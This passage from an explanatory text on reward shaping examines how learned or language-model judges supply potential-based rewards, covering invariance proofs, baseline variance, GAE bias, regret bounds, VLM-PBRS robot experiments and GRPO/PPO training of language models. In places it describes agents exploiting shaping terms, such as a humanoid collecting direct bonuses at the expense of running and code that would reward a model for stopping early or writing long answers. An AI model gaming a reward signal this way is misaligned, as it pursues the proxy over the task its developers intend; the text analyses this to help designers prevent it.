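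When the judge's score is positive, discounting can make the shaping reward negative for a small improvement, and the higher the score, the larger the improvement has to be to earn a positive reward. Müller and Kudenko address this with potentials that grow exponentially with the judge's score. With the right shift, the smallest improvement that earns a positive reward no longer depends on the current score.

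The experiments tested different shifts in four settings. Simple tables were enough for the two grids, while Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) and Mountain Car (rocking a car out of a valley) used neural networks.

| Task | Ordinary reward per step | Potential based on | Shifts b that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, reward at goal | 0 | Distance to goal | Only the recommended one |
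| Grid, cost per step | −1 | Distance to goal | Only the recommended one, and not in every run |
| Cart Pole | +1 | Angle of the pole | Zero or negative |
| Mountain Car | −1 | Speed of the car | 0 and 1, with 1 the best |

In the first grid task, this held for starting estimates of −1, 0 and 1. The distance potential was a perfect guide, but agents with the wrong shift didn't reach the optimal policy within 250,000 steps.

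Extra reward on the last move caused the failed runs in the second grid task. With γ = 0.95, a penalty of 1 per step and estimates starting at zero, the recommended shift lowers every potential by 20. The last move then earns about 20 extra points, even when the episode ends because time is up. Some agents kept returning to the place where an earlier episode had timed out. More exploration would eventually have corrected this, but the agents reached the training limit first.

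### In policy-gradient training, the potential is a baseline

Many programs, including those that train language models, adjust the policy directly instead of choosing actions from a table of Q-values. A policy-gradient method has a policy π with adjustable parameters θ. After each run, it changes θ in proportion to

∇ log π(a | s) × (return from that step onwards).

The first factor is the direction that makes the chosen action more likely. Actions followed by high returns therefore gain probability on average.

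Shaping changes the return from state s onwards by −Φ(s), provided the end state has a potential of zero. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, prove that this leaves the average update unchanged. Once the agent is in s, the change adds −Φ(s) × ∇ log π(a | s) to the update, and the average of ∇ log π(a | s) over the policy's own choices is

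Σ π(a | s) ∇ log π(a | s) = Σ ∇π(a | s) = ∇ Σ π(a | s) = ∇1 = 0,

where the sums run over all actions. The probabilities always add up to 1, so raising some must lower others by the same total.

A quantity subtracted from the return in this way is called a baseline. A baseline, which can't depend on the chosen action, can make the updates less noisy. The judge's score is a baseline, so shaping affects only how noisy the updates are.

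Suppose a one-step task has two actions, which the policy currently chooses equally often. The good action earns 1 and the bad one earns 0. The policy has a single parameter θ, and increasing θ makes the good action more likely. The gradient ∇ log π is 0.5 for the good action and −0.5 for the bad one.

| Judge's score for the state | Update after the good action | Update after the bad action | Average update | Standard deviation |
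|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no shaping) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 10 | −4.5 | 5 | 0.25 | 4.75 |

A score of 0.5, the policy's actual average return, removes all the noise. With a score of 10, the good action becomes less likely each time the agent takes it, and the policy still improves on average only because taking the bad action makes that action less likely by an even larger amount. Averaging the noise from a score of 10 down to the level without shaping would take 361 times as many samples.

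Gupta and colleagues show that, in a one-step task, a positive potential always raises the variance if it is more than twice the reward of every action. They note that this could happen when a designer uses the optimal values as potentials while the policy is still poor. A judge that correctly predicts what an expert would achieve from each state is ideal for a Q-learner with suitable starting values. But when a policy that is still poor is trained with policy gradients, a forecast of its own return usually reduces noise better. Because of these limits, Gupta and colleagues instead learn how to blend the extra reward with the trusted one.

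Programs that already learn a baseline gain even less. A baseline trained on shaped returns learns V^π(s) − Φ(s), so subtracting it from the shaped return cancels the judge's score and leaves the trusted return minus V^π(s), the same as without a judge.

### How a judge's errors can bias the updates

The proof by Gupta and colleagues assumes that the update uses the full return. Full returns are noisy, so most programs partly replace them with the predictions of a critic, a learned estimate V(s) of the return from each state. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, introduced a widely used way to do this. Their method starts from the error in the critic's prediction at each step,

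δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t),

and judges an action by the weighted sum

δ_t + γλδ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …,

where λ is a setting between 0 and 1. Schulman and colleagues observe that δ_t is the ordinary reward plus potential-based shaping with V as the potential. With λ = 1, the sum uses the right discount for shaping, so the critic's later predictions cancel and only the harmless baseline −V(s_t) remains. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives λ = 0.95 as a common starting point, and then they don't fully cancel. The sum keeps an extra

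γ(1 − λ)[V(s_{t+1}) + γλV(s_{t+2}) + (γλ)²V(s_{t+3}) + …].

These are scores of states the agent reaches after acting, so they can favour one action over another. Schulman and colleagues show that the resulting updates are unbiased for any V when λ = 1, but generally biased when λ is lower and V is wrong.

Suppose a developer uses the judge's scores as the critic. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the weights on the later scores add up to about 0.83. If an action leads to a region where the judge overrates every state by 1 point, that action looks about 0.83 points better than it is.

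This can reverse a choice in the three-state task when the bad judge's scores of 10, −20 and 0 are used as the critic. The choice is between going forward at every step and staying in s₀ for one step before going forward until the end.

| λ | Forward at once | Stay once, then forward | Action the update favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −9.10 | −9.29 | Forward |
| 0.95 | −10.05 | −9.69 | Stay |
| 0 | −28.00 | −1.10 | Stay |

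Here λ must be above about 0.98 for the agent to learn the right action. Summing only the first k errors at full weight causes a similar bias, because the term γ^k V(s_{t+k}) remains. With γ = 0.99 and k = 100, this term is still 37% of the judge's score for the state where the sum stops.

Whether the bias lasts depends on whether something corrects the scores. If the judge supplies a shaping reward and the program trains its own critic V, the error at each step becomes

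r_t + γ[Φ(s_{t+1}) + V(s_{t+1})] − [Φ(s_t) + V(s_t)].

The program therefore behaves as if its critic were Φ + V. If V starts near zero, the judge's scores are the starting critic, much as they are the starting values in Q-learning. As V learns from the shaped rewards, it approaches V^π − Φ, so the sum approaches V^π and the judge's errors cancel out. A frozen judge used alone as the critic would keep its errors. Schulman and colleagues warn that bias can make training settle on a policy that isn't a local optimum, however much data it uses. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) describes the choice of λ as a trade-off between sensitivity to the critic's errors and noise from the sampled rewards. An untrusted judge is a reason to keep λ close to 1, at least until the program's own critic has had time to learn.

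### Neural networks and continuous states

When estimates are stored in a table, each update changes only one, so the judge's score for a state stays in place until the agent takes an action there. A neural network uses the same parameters for all states, so an update for one state can change the estimates for many others.

Part of the equivalence survives. A developer can add Φ(s) to the network's output instead of trying to write the scores into its parameters. By the same algebra as before, this network trained on the trusted reward has the same errors as the original network trained with shaping, and the two make the same parameter changes. (Any delayed copy of the network used to compute the errors must include Φ too.)

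But in a neural network, starting values set from the judge's scores can change before the agent reaches the states they apply to. Müller and Kudenko didn't try to match their shift to the networks' starting estimates in Cart Pole and Mountain Car, because the estimates for unvisited states can change at any time. Lobel, Gottesman and colleagues report in *Optimistic Initialization for Exploration in Continuous Control* that optimism can quickly disappear from a neural network when a designer adds it naively. Even if a judge correctly gives a distant region a high score, training elsewhere might cancel it before the agent gets there.

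Q-learning with neural networks has no general guarantee of reaching the optimal values, so the argument that experience will eventually correct any first guess is also weaker. Bahrpeyma similarly points out that proofs for values stored in tables don't establish how methods that use the agent's own value estimates as potentials behave with neural networks and replayed experience.

Shaping can also have an advantage over starting values when states are continuous. Wiewiora notes that the potential can be any function of the state, even when the learner represents states crudely. Suppose a robot's table divides a room into one-metre squares. The table can store only one starting value per action in each square, but a judge looking at the camera image can score every position separately and reward progress within a square. The two methods are no longer equivalent in this case. The potential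 still leaves the task's optimal policies unchanged, but it can affect which policy the robot learns, because the table averages over positions with different shaping rewards.

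## How much does a good or bad judge change the speed of learning?

The judge's scores give the agent a first guess that experience later corrects. We can calculate how much that guess helps in a small task, but for a robot with a camera we have to measure it by experiment. Müller and Kudenko ran such an experiment in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*. Their method, VLM-PBRS, learns a potential from the answers of a small vision-language model, which takes images as well as text.

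### From image comparisons to a potential

A simulated robot arm first acts without guidance for 10,000 steps while the program stores camera images. After that, every 4,000 steps, the program draws 20 random pairs of images and shows each pair to the vision-language model with a short goal such as "Open a drawer." The model describes what the images have in common and how they differ with respect to the goal. It then outputs 0 if the first image is closer to the goal, 1 if the second is, and −1 if there is no difference. A run of a million steps needs only about 5,000 comparisons.

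A neural network turns the comparisons into a score r for each image. The program trains it so that the probability of preferring image i to image j is

e^(r_i) / (e^(r_i) + e^(r_j)),

which is known as the Bradley–Terry model. The potential is then

Φ(s) = 0.9 × 1 / (1 + e^(−r(s))),

except in the final state of a run, where it is zero. Each time the network has learned from new comparisons, the code recomputes the shaping rewards of all the moves it has stored.

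The factor 0.9 follows Müller and Kudenko's earlier advice to keep the potential below the reward for success, which is 1 here. Setting the potential to zero at the end of a run keeps the judge's last score out of the return. In these experiments a run ends only when time is up, so the zero applies to whatever state the robot is in then.

Wrong answers from the judge flatten the potential. If the judge sees the same two images many times and picks the better one with probability p, the fitted scores differ by ln(p/(1 − p)). With the scores centred on zero, the better image's potential is higher by 0.56 when p is 95%, by 0.24 when p is 75% and by 0.05 when p is 55%. A judge that is reliably wrong is the most misleading, because one that guesses at random produces a nearly flat potential, which does little good or harm.

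### Results on seven simulated tasks

Müller and Kudenko used four tasks from Meta-World, where a robot arm handles one object on a table, and three from Franka Kitchen, where the arm works in a cluttered kitchen. The trusted reward is 1 for every step on which the object is in its goal position and 0 otherwise. The judges were Ovis2 (16 billion parameters) in Meta-World and Qwen3-VL (8 billion) in Franka Kitchen, both small enough to run on a single graphics card.

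Müller and Kudenko compared VLM-PBRS with the sparse reward alone, a hand-written dense reward, and RL-VLM-F, an earlier method that learns scores from the same kind of comparisons but uses them directly as rewards. For a fair comparison, they added the sparse reward to RL-VLM-F. Each setting had five training runs. The table orders the tasks by how often the judge's preferences were correct. Always choosing the first image would score 49.5%, because the test also paired each image with itself.

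| Task | Judge's accuracy | Comparisons used as a potential | Comparisons used directly as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open microwave | 75.3% | Faster than sparse reward | Similar to the potential |
| Turn burner knob | 70.2% | Faster than sparse reward | Hurt learning |
| Flip light switch | 60.4% | Faster than sparse reward | Hurt learning |
| Press button | 59.4% | Faster than sparse and hand-written rewards | Hurt learning |
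| Open window | 54.7% | Faster than sparse reward | Similar to the potential |
| Open door | 48.5% | Slightly better than sparse reward | Could fall below sparse reward |
| Open drawer | 47.7% | Slightly better than sparse reward | Could fall below sparse reward |

The judge's accuracy didn't predict whether using its feedback directly would hurt learning. Direct use hurt learning when accuracy was 70.2% but not when it was 54.7%, presumably because the effect depends on which images the judge gets wrong. With the potential, the agents in the button and window tasks approached the optimal policy within about 200,000 steps. Learning in the kitchen was slower and less reliable, even though the judge was more accurate there.

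For the button, a judge with 59.4% accuracy beat the hand-written reward, even though that reward uses exact positions that the agent otherwise can't see. The hand-written reward isn't potential-based, and Müller and Kudenko say it can lead to suboptimal policies, as in this task. It may therefore have rewarded slightly the wrong behaviour.

Accuracy also understates how informative some of these judges' answers were. Ovis2 chose the second image in 81% to 94% of its answers. In the window task it chose the first image only 639 times out of 10,000, but its overall accuracy implies that roughly 90% of those choices were right. Since the program draws pairs in random order, the bias toward the second image mostly averages out, and the remaining information favors the correct image. In the drawer task, however, the same calculation implies that about two-thirds of the first-image choices were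 wrong.

These accuracies come from 100 images per task, taken from two to four runs by expert policies. A robot that is still learning produces more unusual images, and the judge may be more or less accurate on them.

Five runs per setting are also few for this kind of task. With the sparse reward, a run either finds the goal by chance and then improves quickly, or never finds it and scores zero. Suppose two of five sparse runs and all five shaped runs find the goal. If shaping made no difference, all three failures would still be sparse runs about 8% of the time. The consistent direction of the results across tasks is better evidence than any single comparison.

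### Judges that are wrong on purpose

Tasks differ in difficulty as well as in how accurate the judge is, so to isolate the effect of accuracy, Müller and Kudenko replaced the judge in the door task with a program that knew the right answers and flipped each one with a fixed probability. They ran 20 training runs at each accuracy level. Agents learned faster as accuracy rose, with gains from 60% upwards. Below 50%, they tended to do worse at first than with the sparse reward, but they still learned to optimise the trusted reward even when every label was wrong.

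The invariance proof explains part of this. With inverted labels, the agent gets a reward at first for moving away from the handle but loses it again later, so all runs that never open the door still have the same training return. As the agent's value estimates improve, it has less reason to prefer one way of failing over another. It is then in roughly the same position as an agent with only the sparse reward.

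The reward for success is also much larger than any reward the judge can add. A robot that opens the door after 100 steps and keeps it open until step 500 has a discounted return of about 36, while the potential never exceeds 0.9. Once the robot has opened the door a few times, the wrong labels have little influence. Müller and Kudenko attribute the first successes to exploration by the learning algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), which rewards the agent for keeping its actions partly random.

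Müller and Kudenko also report that the shaped runs outperformed the sparse baseline at every accuracy level, including zero. Since the runs with wrong labels started slowly, this can be true only if they overtook the baseline later. They suggest that shaping may have made exploration more efficient even when it pointed the agent in the wrong direction. This is possible because an agent that waits in a state with a positive potential loses a little reward at each step, which discourages standing still, much as optimistic starting values do.

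An advantage that appears even when all the labels are wrong could come from a difference in how much experience the agents stored, rather than from the potential. By default, agents that used the judge learned from their latest 200,000 moves, while agents with the sparse reward learned from their latest 1,000,000. The smaller store makes the agent practise on more recent experience. Sparse-reward runs with the smaller store would show whether this explains the advantage.

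Random flips also do less harm than a real judge's mistakes, which may overrate the same wrong place every time. Even the always-wrong labels only push the robot away from the goal, without making one dead end attractive. A small calculation shows how long an agent that learns a table of values could stay in such a dead end. Suppose the judge gives the dead end a potential of 0.9, its true value is 0, and the agent values leaving at 0.1. If the judge's scores are the starting values, each step of waiting multiplies the estimate for waiting by 1 − α(1 − γ), where α is the learning rate and γ is the discount factor. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, a greedy agent waits about 2,200 steps before it leaves. With γ = 0.999, it waits about 22,000. Raising the score tenfold, to 9, adds only about 2,300 steps when γ = 0.99. The discount factor can therefore matter more than the size of the judge's mistake.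 This is one way a bad potential "can slow learning arbitrarily", as Hounwanou and colleagues warn.

All these robots were simulated. Engineers also use learned potentials on real robots. For example, *Beyond Pixels* (2026) adds a learned potential to a reward of 0 or 1 for manipulation tasks. But testing many levels of accuracy on hardware would be slow. Twenty runs of a million steps, at ten steps per second, would take one robot 23 days of continuous movement. A real robot can also damage itself or its surroundings while learning from a bad judge, and a learning curve from a simulator doesn't show that damage.

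More accurate judges are already available, at least for tasks described in text. *World Potential Model* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven general-purpose models on which of two partly finished attempts at a household or science task had made more progress. The models were right 80% to 98% of the time without any training for this. Removing near-ties from the household tasks made the test somewhat easier, but these accuracies are well within the range where shaping helped in the door experiment.

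### When shaping barely helps, or hurts

Potential-based shaping helps less when the trusted reward is already dense. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to run at a commanded speed. At every step, the basic reward already measured how well the robot followed the command. They added three hand-written terms, for staying upright, keeping the body at a height of 0.6 metres and moving the legs symmetrically. They tried the terms both as direct rewards and as potentials, with ten runs for each version.

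The potentials made learning only slightly faster and the final return slightly higher. Their clearer benefit was consistency, as the variance between runs was 0.946 with potentials, 1.905 with direct rewards and 2.025 with the basic reward alone. Jeon and colleagues also varied the weight of each term from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. The agents with potentials performed much the same across this range, while those with large direct rewards collected them at the expense of the running task. Even at the tuned weights, agents with direct rewards kept their bodies at an average height of 0.596 metres, almost exactly the suggested height. Agents with potentials averaged 0.639 metres, so the suggestion influenced their final behaviour less.

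This version of shaping wasn't strictly policy-invariant. The learner used γ = 0.99, but Jeon and colleagues left the discount out of the shaping reward because they found training more stable without it. As calculated earlier, this omission adds (1 − γ)Φ(s') to the reward at each step. Here that is a hundredth of what a direct reward of the same weight would add, which may be why the potentials stayed harmless even at ten times their tuned weight.

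Shaping can slow learning even when the potential is reasonable. In *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021) tested shaping on simulated robots with 30 random seeds per setting. They designed the potential by hand for a reaching task and fitted it to the returns of earlier policies for four tasks with dense rewards. Agents trained with SAC did worse with shaping than with the original reward. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the change in the scale of the rewards, to which SAC is sensitive. VLM-PBRS also used SAC and did well, so the algorithm alone can't be the cause. One difference is the size of the potential. The reaching task's potential included 100 times the distance to the target, while the trusted reward was −1 per step. VLM-PBRS capped its potential at 0.9.

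In another recent experiment, a pilot by Hounwanou and colleagues, an agent guided by a language-model planner solved a small key-and-door task 9.3% of the time, compared with 28.1% for an ordinary agent. This was their experiment without shaping, so it doesn't measure the speed of shaped learning. It is also weak evidence about the planner, because each run lasted only 30,000 steps and the task usually takes about 500,000.

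### Bounds on learning with advice

The invariance theorem doesn't say how fast an agent learns. To measure how much advice speeds up learning, theorists usually bound the regret, the total reward an agent loses by not following an optimal policy from the start. With S states, A actions, H steps per run and T steps in total, the best possible worst-case regret without advice is √(H²SAT). This bound and all those below leave out constants and logarithms. Since the regret grows more slowly than T, the average loss per step shrinks towards zero.

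Golowich and Moitra (2021), in *Can Q-Learning be Improved with Advice?*, suppose that the agent starts with a prediction Q̃(s, a) of every optimal Q-value. Their good case requires that the prediction never underestimates the best action in any state. It may overestimate anything, but each overestimate that makes a bad action look at least as good as the best one, or that overrates the best action itself, joins what they call the fooling set. If this set has F members and each state has only one best action, their algorithm's regret is at most about

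√(H⁵FT).

The number of the judge's mistakes that could fool the agent replaces SA, the number of state-action pairs. If the judge overrates 50 actions among a million, the agent mainly has to investigate those 50.

Average accuracy is a poor guide to a judge's usefulness, partly because advice can be almost entirely correct and still be useless. In an example from Golowich and Moitra with one state, the best action gives a reward of 1 and every other action gives slightly less. The judge predicts the lower reward for all of them. With 100 actions, it is right about 99, but its predictions don't show which action is best, so the agent has to search as if it had no advice. If the judge's one mistake is instead about a bad action, the agent only has to check that action.

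When the advice can be arbitrarily bad, Golowich and Moitra add a period of exploration that doesn't rely on it. The agent also keeps upper and lower limits on each value, based on its own experience, and corrects predictions that conflict with them. A setting λ between 0 and 1 controls how much it explores in this way. The regret is then at most about

√(λH¹⁰SAT) + √(H⁵FT) with good advice, and √(H¹⁰SAT/λ) with any advice at all.

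Setting λ to 0.01 makes the first term ten times smaller than at λ = 1, but it also makes the bound for bad advice ten times larger. The agent still learns eventually, regardless of what the judge predicts, and the designer chooses how much delay to risk by setting λ.

The powers of H make these bounds hard to use for long tasks. Even the simpler bound, √(H⁵FT), is lower than the best bound without advice only if F is below SA/H³. For runs of 100 steps, that means fewer than one fooling mistake per million state-action pairs. Golowich and Moitra didn't try to make these powers as small as possible, so the practical gain could be much larger than the bounds imply.

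Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, ask instead how much of the environment a judge can save the agent from exploring. Their judge supplies an estimate Ṽ(s) of the best return from each state, and they assume a known factor β for which

V*(s) ≤ βṼ(s) in every state.

The algorithm never lets its own estimate for a state exceed βṼ(s). It also scales its exploration bonus, an extra reward for rarely tried actions, by the judge's estimates. An action whose best possible outcome under this cap is clearly worse than the optimum soon drops out, along with any states the agent can reach only through such actions. If S_remain states are left and Ṽ_max is the judge's highest estimate, the main part of the regret is at most about

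HβṼ_max √(S_remain A T).

The rest of the bound grows only with the logarithm of T. Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a long corridor with the goal at the left-hand end. A judge that rules out the right-hand half removes half the states, which cuts the main part of the bound by about 29%. The judge also replaces H² in the bound with HβṼ_max, which can save more. If a task gives a reward of 1 once, for success, no return exceeds 1, so a judge that reflects this can replace one factor of H, which may be several hundred, with roughly β.

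Bad advice is more dangerous here than in potential-based shaping. If the judge gives a score of 0 to a state on the only route to the goal, no value of β satisfies the assumption. The cap then holds the agent's estimate for that state at 0 permanently, and the agent may never go there. A larger β can guard against milder underestimates, but it rules out fewer states and raises the bound. In simulations by Gupta and colleagues, β = 1.2 and β = 1.5 gave similar results, while very large values slowed learning. Letting the program choose among several values of β during training worked about as well as knowing the right one when the judge's errors were moderate. The judges' scores were the true values multiplied by random factors within the allowed range, so none of these simulations tested a judge that broke the assumption.

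Cheng and colleagues use the judge's estimate h(s) to shorten the task. The agent receives the reward

r + (1 − λ)γh(s')

and learns with the smaller discount factor λγ, where λ is again between 0 and 1 but now sets how far the agent looks ahead for itself. With γ = 0.99, rewards matter over roughly 1/(1 − γ) = 100 steps. Setting λ = 0.95 reduces this to about 17 steps, and h stands in for everything later. Cheng and colleagues show that this is the same as potential-based shaping in a task with the shorter discount. Ordinary shaping keeps the long discount, so even with a perfect potential, the learner still tries to work out distant consequences that the potential has already taken into account.

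They prove that a policy's shortfall under the trusted reward is the sum of two parts. One comes from not having solved the shorter task perfectly. The other, the bias, comes from having solved the shorter task instead of the real one. If h is within ε of V* in every state, after adding any constant, the bias is at most

ε(1 − λγ)² / (1 − γ)².

With the settings above, this is about 35ε. At λ = 1 the bias disappears, because the agent is solving the original task. Cheng and colleagues therefore raise λ towards 1 during training, so the judge guides the agent early on and has no influence at the end. If λ stays below 1, a bad judge can change the optimal policy. They show this in a chain of ten states where a short-sighted policy goes the wrong way. With that policy's values as h and λ = 0.5, the agent doesn't learn the optimal policy. A random policy earns even less from the starting state,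 but its values work much better as h because they rank the states in much the same order as V* does.

The three analyses differ on which mistakes are worst. Golowich and Moitra, like Gupta and colleagues, require that the judge not underrate good options, because the agent may fail to try options that are underrated. Cheng and colleagues find that a cautious judge is often better, since the agent treats h as real future reward and can pursue an overestimate. A designer who wants one of these speed-ups therefore needs to know which way the judge tends to err. Potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policies without that knowledge, but none of these bounds gives the time an agent using it will take to recover from a bad judge.

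## Does the guarantee hold when training language models?

The invariance theorem applies to language models without modification. But some common training methods cancel confined feedback completely, and others alter it so that the guarantee no longer holds.

### Text as a decision process

A language model writes text one token at a time. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers, describes this as an MDP. The state is the prefix, meaning the prompt plus everything written so far. The action is the next token, and the reward comes at the end of the answer. For an agent that uses tools, the action can instead be a whole turn, such as reasoning followed by a search. The state is then the conversation so far, including the search results. An answer to a hard mathematics problem can exceed 30,000 tokens, and agents often take 10 to 100 turns. Developers usually don't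 discount rewards in such tasks, so γ is 1 below unless stated otherwise.

In language model training, a potential is a score for unfinished work, such as the judge's estimate of the chance that the final answer will be correct. Many training runs penalise the model for drifting from its starting version. This penalty doesn't affect the theorem, for the same reason that an entropy bonus doesn't.

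Unlike a position in a maze, a prefix contains its own history, so only one route leads to it. For any rewards a judge might give for individual steps, we can define Φ as their total along the route to each prefix. The reward for each step is then exactly the new Φ minus the old one. Every possible bonus therefore has the potential-based form, including one point per exclamation mark.

All the protection here thus comes from the rule that a finished answer must have a potential of zero, and none from the form alone. Under this rule, the last step subtracts all the points the model earned for exclamation marks, which it would otherwise keep.

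### One reward for a whole answer

Suppose the whole answer counts as a single action. The run starts at the prompt x and ends one step later, so the shaping reward is 0 − Φ(x) whatever the model writes. Since Φ(x) is the judge's rating of the prompt alone, it can't favour one answer over another.

The same thing happens in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), even when the judge scores every step. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced this method, which samples several answers to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. Each answer gets an advantage, which sets how strongly training reinforces or discourages it:

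A_i = (r_i − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards in the group).

Every token in the answer gets this advantage. If two of eight answers are correct, the correct ones get 1.73 and the others −0.58.

Suppose the judge scores the prefix at the end of each step, and the final potential is zero. The potentials in between cancel as usual, so each answer's shaping rewards add up to −Φ(x), regardless of its length or quality. The group's average reward also falls by Φ(x) and the standard deviation doesn't change, so every advantage is the same as it would be without the judge. In the earlier policy-gradient examples, shaping preserved the average update but changed the noise, whereas here it changes neither.

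Yi and Song (2026) illustrate this in *HARNESSMDP*, although they don't mention the cancellation. They train a small controller that runs a frozen language model by choosing one of seven operations at each step, such as retrieving information, checking a draft or submitting the answer. They prove that potential-based rewards with a final potential of zero leave the controller's optimal policies unchanged, and that a direct bonus for an operation such as checking can change them. But they set the potential to zero everywhere in their experiments, so the controller learned only from final scores.

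Leaving out the shaping reward lost nothing, because the training method would have cancelled it. The method gives every decision in a run the same weight, based on how far the run's total reward exceeds the average for that task. All runs of a task that start from the same state would have received the same total shaping reward, so subtracting the average would have removed it. The reported gains of 18.2 points on a customer-service benchmark, 13.2 on a database benchmark and 10.0 on coding are therefore evidence for learning from outcomes and don't test shaping. The same scoring procedure supplied both the training rewards and the test results.

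### Credit for individual steps

Confined feedback can help only if different steps in an answer receive different credit. The simplest way is to give each token the sum of the rewards from its own step onwards. For a token in step k of an answer with trusted reward R, this sum is

R − Φ(s_(k−1)),

where s_(k−1) is the prefix just before the step. The judge's score is again a baseline, but each step now has its own.

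Suppose a model solves a problem 25% of the time, and the judge's scores are correct estimates of its chance of success. In one answer, the first step raises that chance to 75%, the second contains a mistake that cuts it to 10%, and the answer fails.

| Step | Judge's score before the step | Shaping reward | Sum from this step on | Reward minus group average, no judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (good) | 0.25 | +0.50 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
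| 2 (mistake) | 0.75 | −0.65 | −0.75 | −0.25 |
| 3 | 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.25 |

The judge shifts most of the blame to the second step, where it belongs. But the good first step still gets −0.25 instead of +0.50, because its sum includes what went wrong later. It gets +0.50 only on average, because three quarters of the answers that begin this way succeed and give it +0.75.

GRPO already provides some credit of this kind without a judge. Sullivan and Koller (2026) point out in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* that answers in a group often begin with the same tokens. The updates to this shared opening add up, so its effective reward is the average result of all the answers that begin with it. A judge is worth the extra computation only if it improves on this estimate.

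### A search agent with confined feedback

*TIPS* (Xie, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) gives credit for each turn to models that answer questions by searching Wikipedia, with at most four searches per question. The judge is a frozen copy of the model in training, replaced with a newer copy every 200 updates. The potential at each point in a conversation is the logarithm of the probability that the judge assigns to the accepted answers at that point. The reward for each turn is a constant, α, times the change in this potential. Training therefore requires the right answers but no labels for individual turns.

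Their equation sets the final potential to zero. They train with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which uses a learned critic, and they sum the later rewards in full (λ = 1). The shaping therefore shifts this sum by the same amount for every token in a turn, −α times the potential of the conversation before that turn. A search that finds the answer gets the same shift as a useless search from the same conversation, so the shaping again works only as a baseline.

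If the potential uses logarithms, the last shaping reward can be large. Suppose the teacher gives the accepted answers a probability of 1% just before the model answers. The potential is then −4.6, and with α = 0.2 the last shaping reward is +0.92, nearly as much as the reward of 1 for a correct answer. Code that omitted this term would reward the model for stopping wherever the teacher was most confident of the right answer.

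On seven question-answering benchmarks, a model with 7 billion parameters gave exactly correct answers 41.7% of the time when trained with shaping, compared with 37.3% with ordinary PPO and 28.5% with GRPO, which collapsed during training. Across five models, the relative gain over PPO ranged from 7.3% to 34.0%, and shaping took about 12% more computation. Accuracy with ordinary PPO also drifted down late in training, while the shaped runs levelled off at a higher accuracy. A better baseline could produce this difference.

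Xie and colleagues also tried other teachers. The next table gives the average percentage of exactly correct answers. (The PPO figure for Qwen3-4B follows from the relative gains they report.)

| Model in training | PPO, no teacher | Frozen copy of itself | Qwen3-4B trained with TIPS | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.3 | 41.7 | 30.0 | 29.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.1 | 48.4 | 45.9 | 43.0 |

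The 7-billion-parameter model did much worse with either of two other models as its teacher than with no teacher, even though both teachers were at least as good at the task as it was. Xie and colleagues conclude that a teacher has to behave like the model being trained. This fits the earlier point that a good baseline predicts the returns of the policy being trained, since another model's confidence predicts those returns poorly.

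If the code follows the equation, these teachers didn't change which policy is optimal, but they still lowered the model's score by 7 or 8 points within 500 updates. Xie and colleagues also gave the same model an unconfined reward of 0.1 for every working search, which did about as much damage and left it at 29.5%. The guarantee about optimal policies therefore gave no practical protection in a run of this length.

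### Crediting a step at once

The good first step in the table above received a shaping reward of +0.50, but its token credit was −0.25 because the answer later failed. One way to avoid this is to base each step's credit only on its own change in potential and ignore what follows. *PGPO* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that carry out household tasks in a text-based world or shop on a simulated website.

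They address the problem that ordinary outcome rewards treat all actions in failed runs alike. In one example, the agent must put a heated mug in a cabinet. In one failed run, it opens the right cabinet but later wanders off. In another, it uselessly goes to the cabinet where it already stands. Because both runs fail, outcome rewards rate both actions as equally bad.

Their potentials come from the trusted reward, without a judge. The program averages the returns from all the moments in a group of runs when the agent saw the same text. An action's raw score is the average for the text the agent sees next minus the average for the current text. Opening the cabinet scores well if other runs that reached the open cabinet succeeded.

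The program then standardises these scores across all actions taken from the same observation, and adds the result to an ordinary outcome-based advantage. It gives this addition less weight as the agent's success rate on the task rises. Zheng and colleagues state that their method doesn't have the policy invariance of potential-based shaping. They report strong results compared with other group-based methods.

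An untrusted judge would be more dangerous in this design. Using only one change in potential is like training with the judge as the critic and λ = 0, so nothing later cancels an error in the judge's score for the next state. Potentials averaged from real outcomes become more accurate with more runs, but a judge's mistakes may remain.

Standardising can also give the judge a strong influence even when its scores barely differ. If the agent took two actions equally often, and one raises the potential by 0.001 while the other leaves it unchanged, their standardised scores are +1 and −1.

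### Normalising before summing

GRPO also has a version for process rewards, described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) and in *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (He, Mu and colleagues, 2025). It pools the rewards of all steps in all answers to a prompt, then normalises each reward by subtracting the pool's mean μ and dividing by its standard deviation σ. A token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards from its own step onwards.

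With potential-based rewards and a final potential of zero, a token in step k of an answer with K steps gets

[R − Φ(s_(k−1)) − (K − k + 1)μ] / σ.

The first two terms are the harmless ones from before. The third is μ times the number of steps left, which depends on what the model does next. If μ is positive, each further step lowers the model's total reward, so training favours short answers. A negative μ has the opposite effect, so training favours long ones.

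The judge can decide which of these happens. Adding up all the rewards in the group gives

μ = (success rate − Φ(x)) / (average number of steps per answer).

So if the judge's score for the prompt is higher than the model's success rate, training favours long answers. In ordinary GRPO, the score for the prompt has no effect.

For example, suppose a group has eight answers with 40 steps in total. The one correct answer takes 2 steps, six wrong answers take 4 steps each, and the other wrong answer takes 14. The table gives the advantage of each answer's first token before division by σ.

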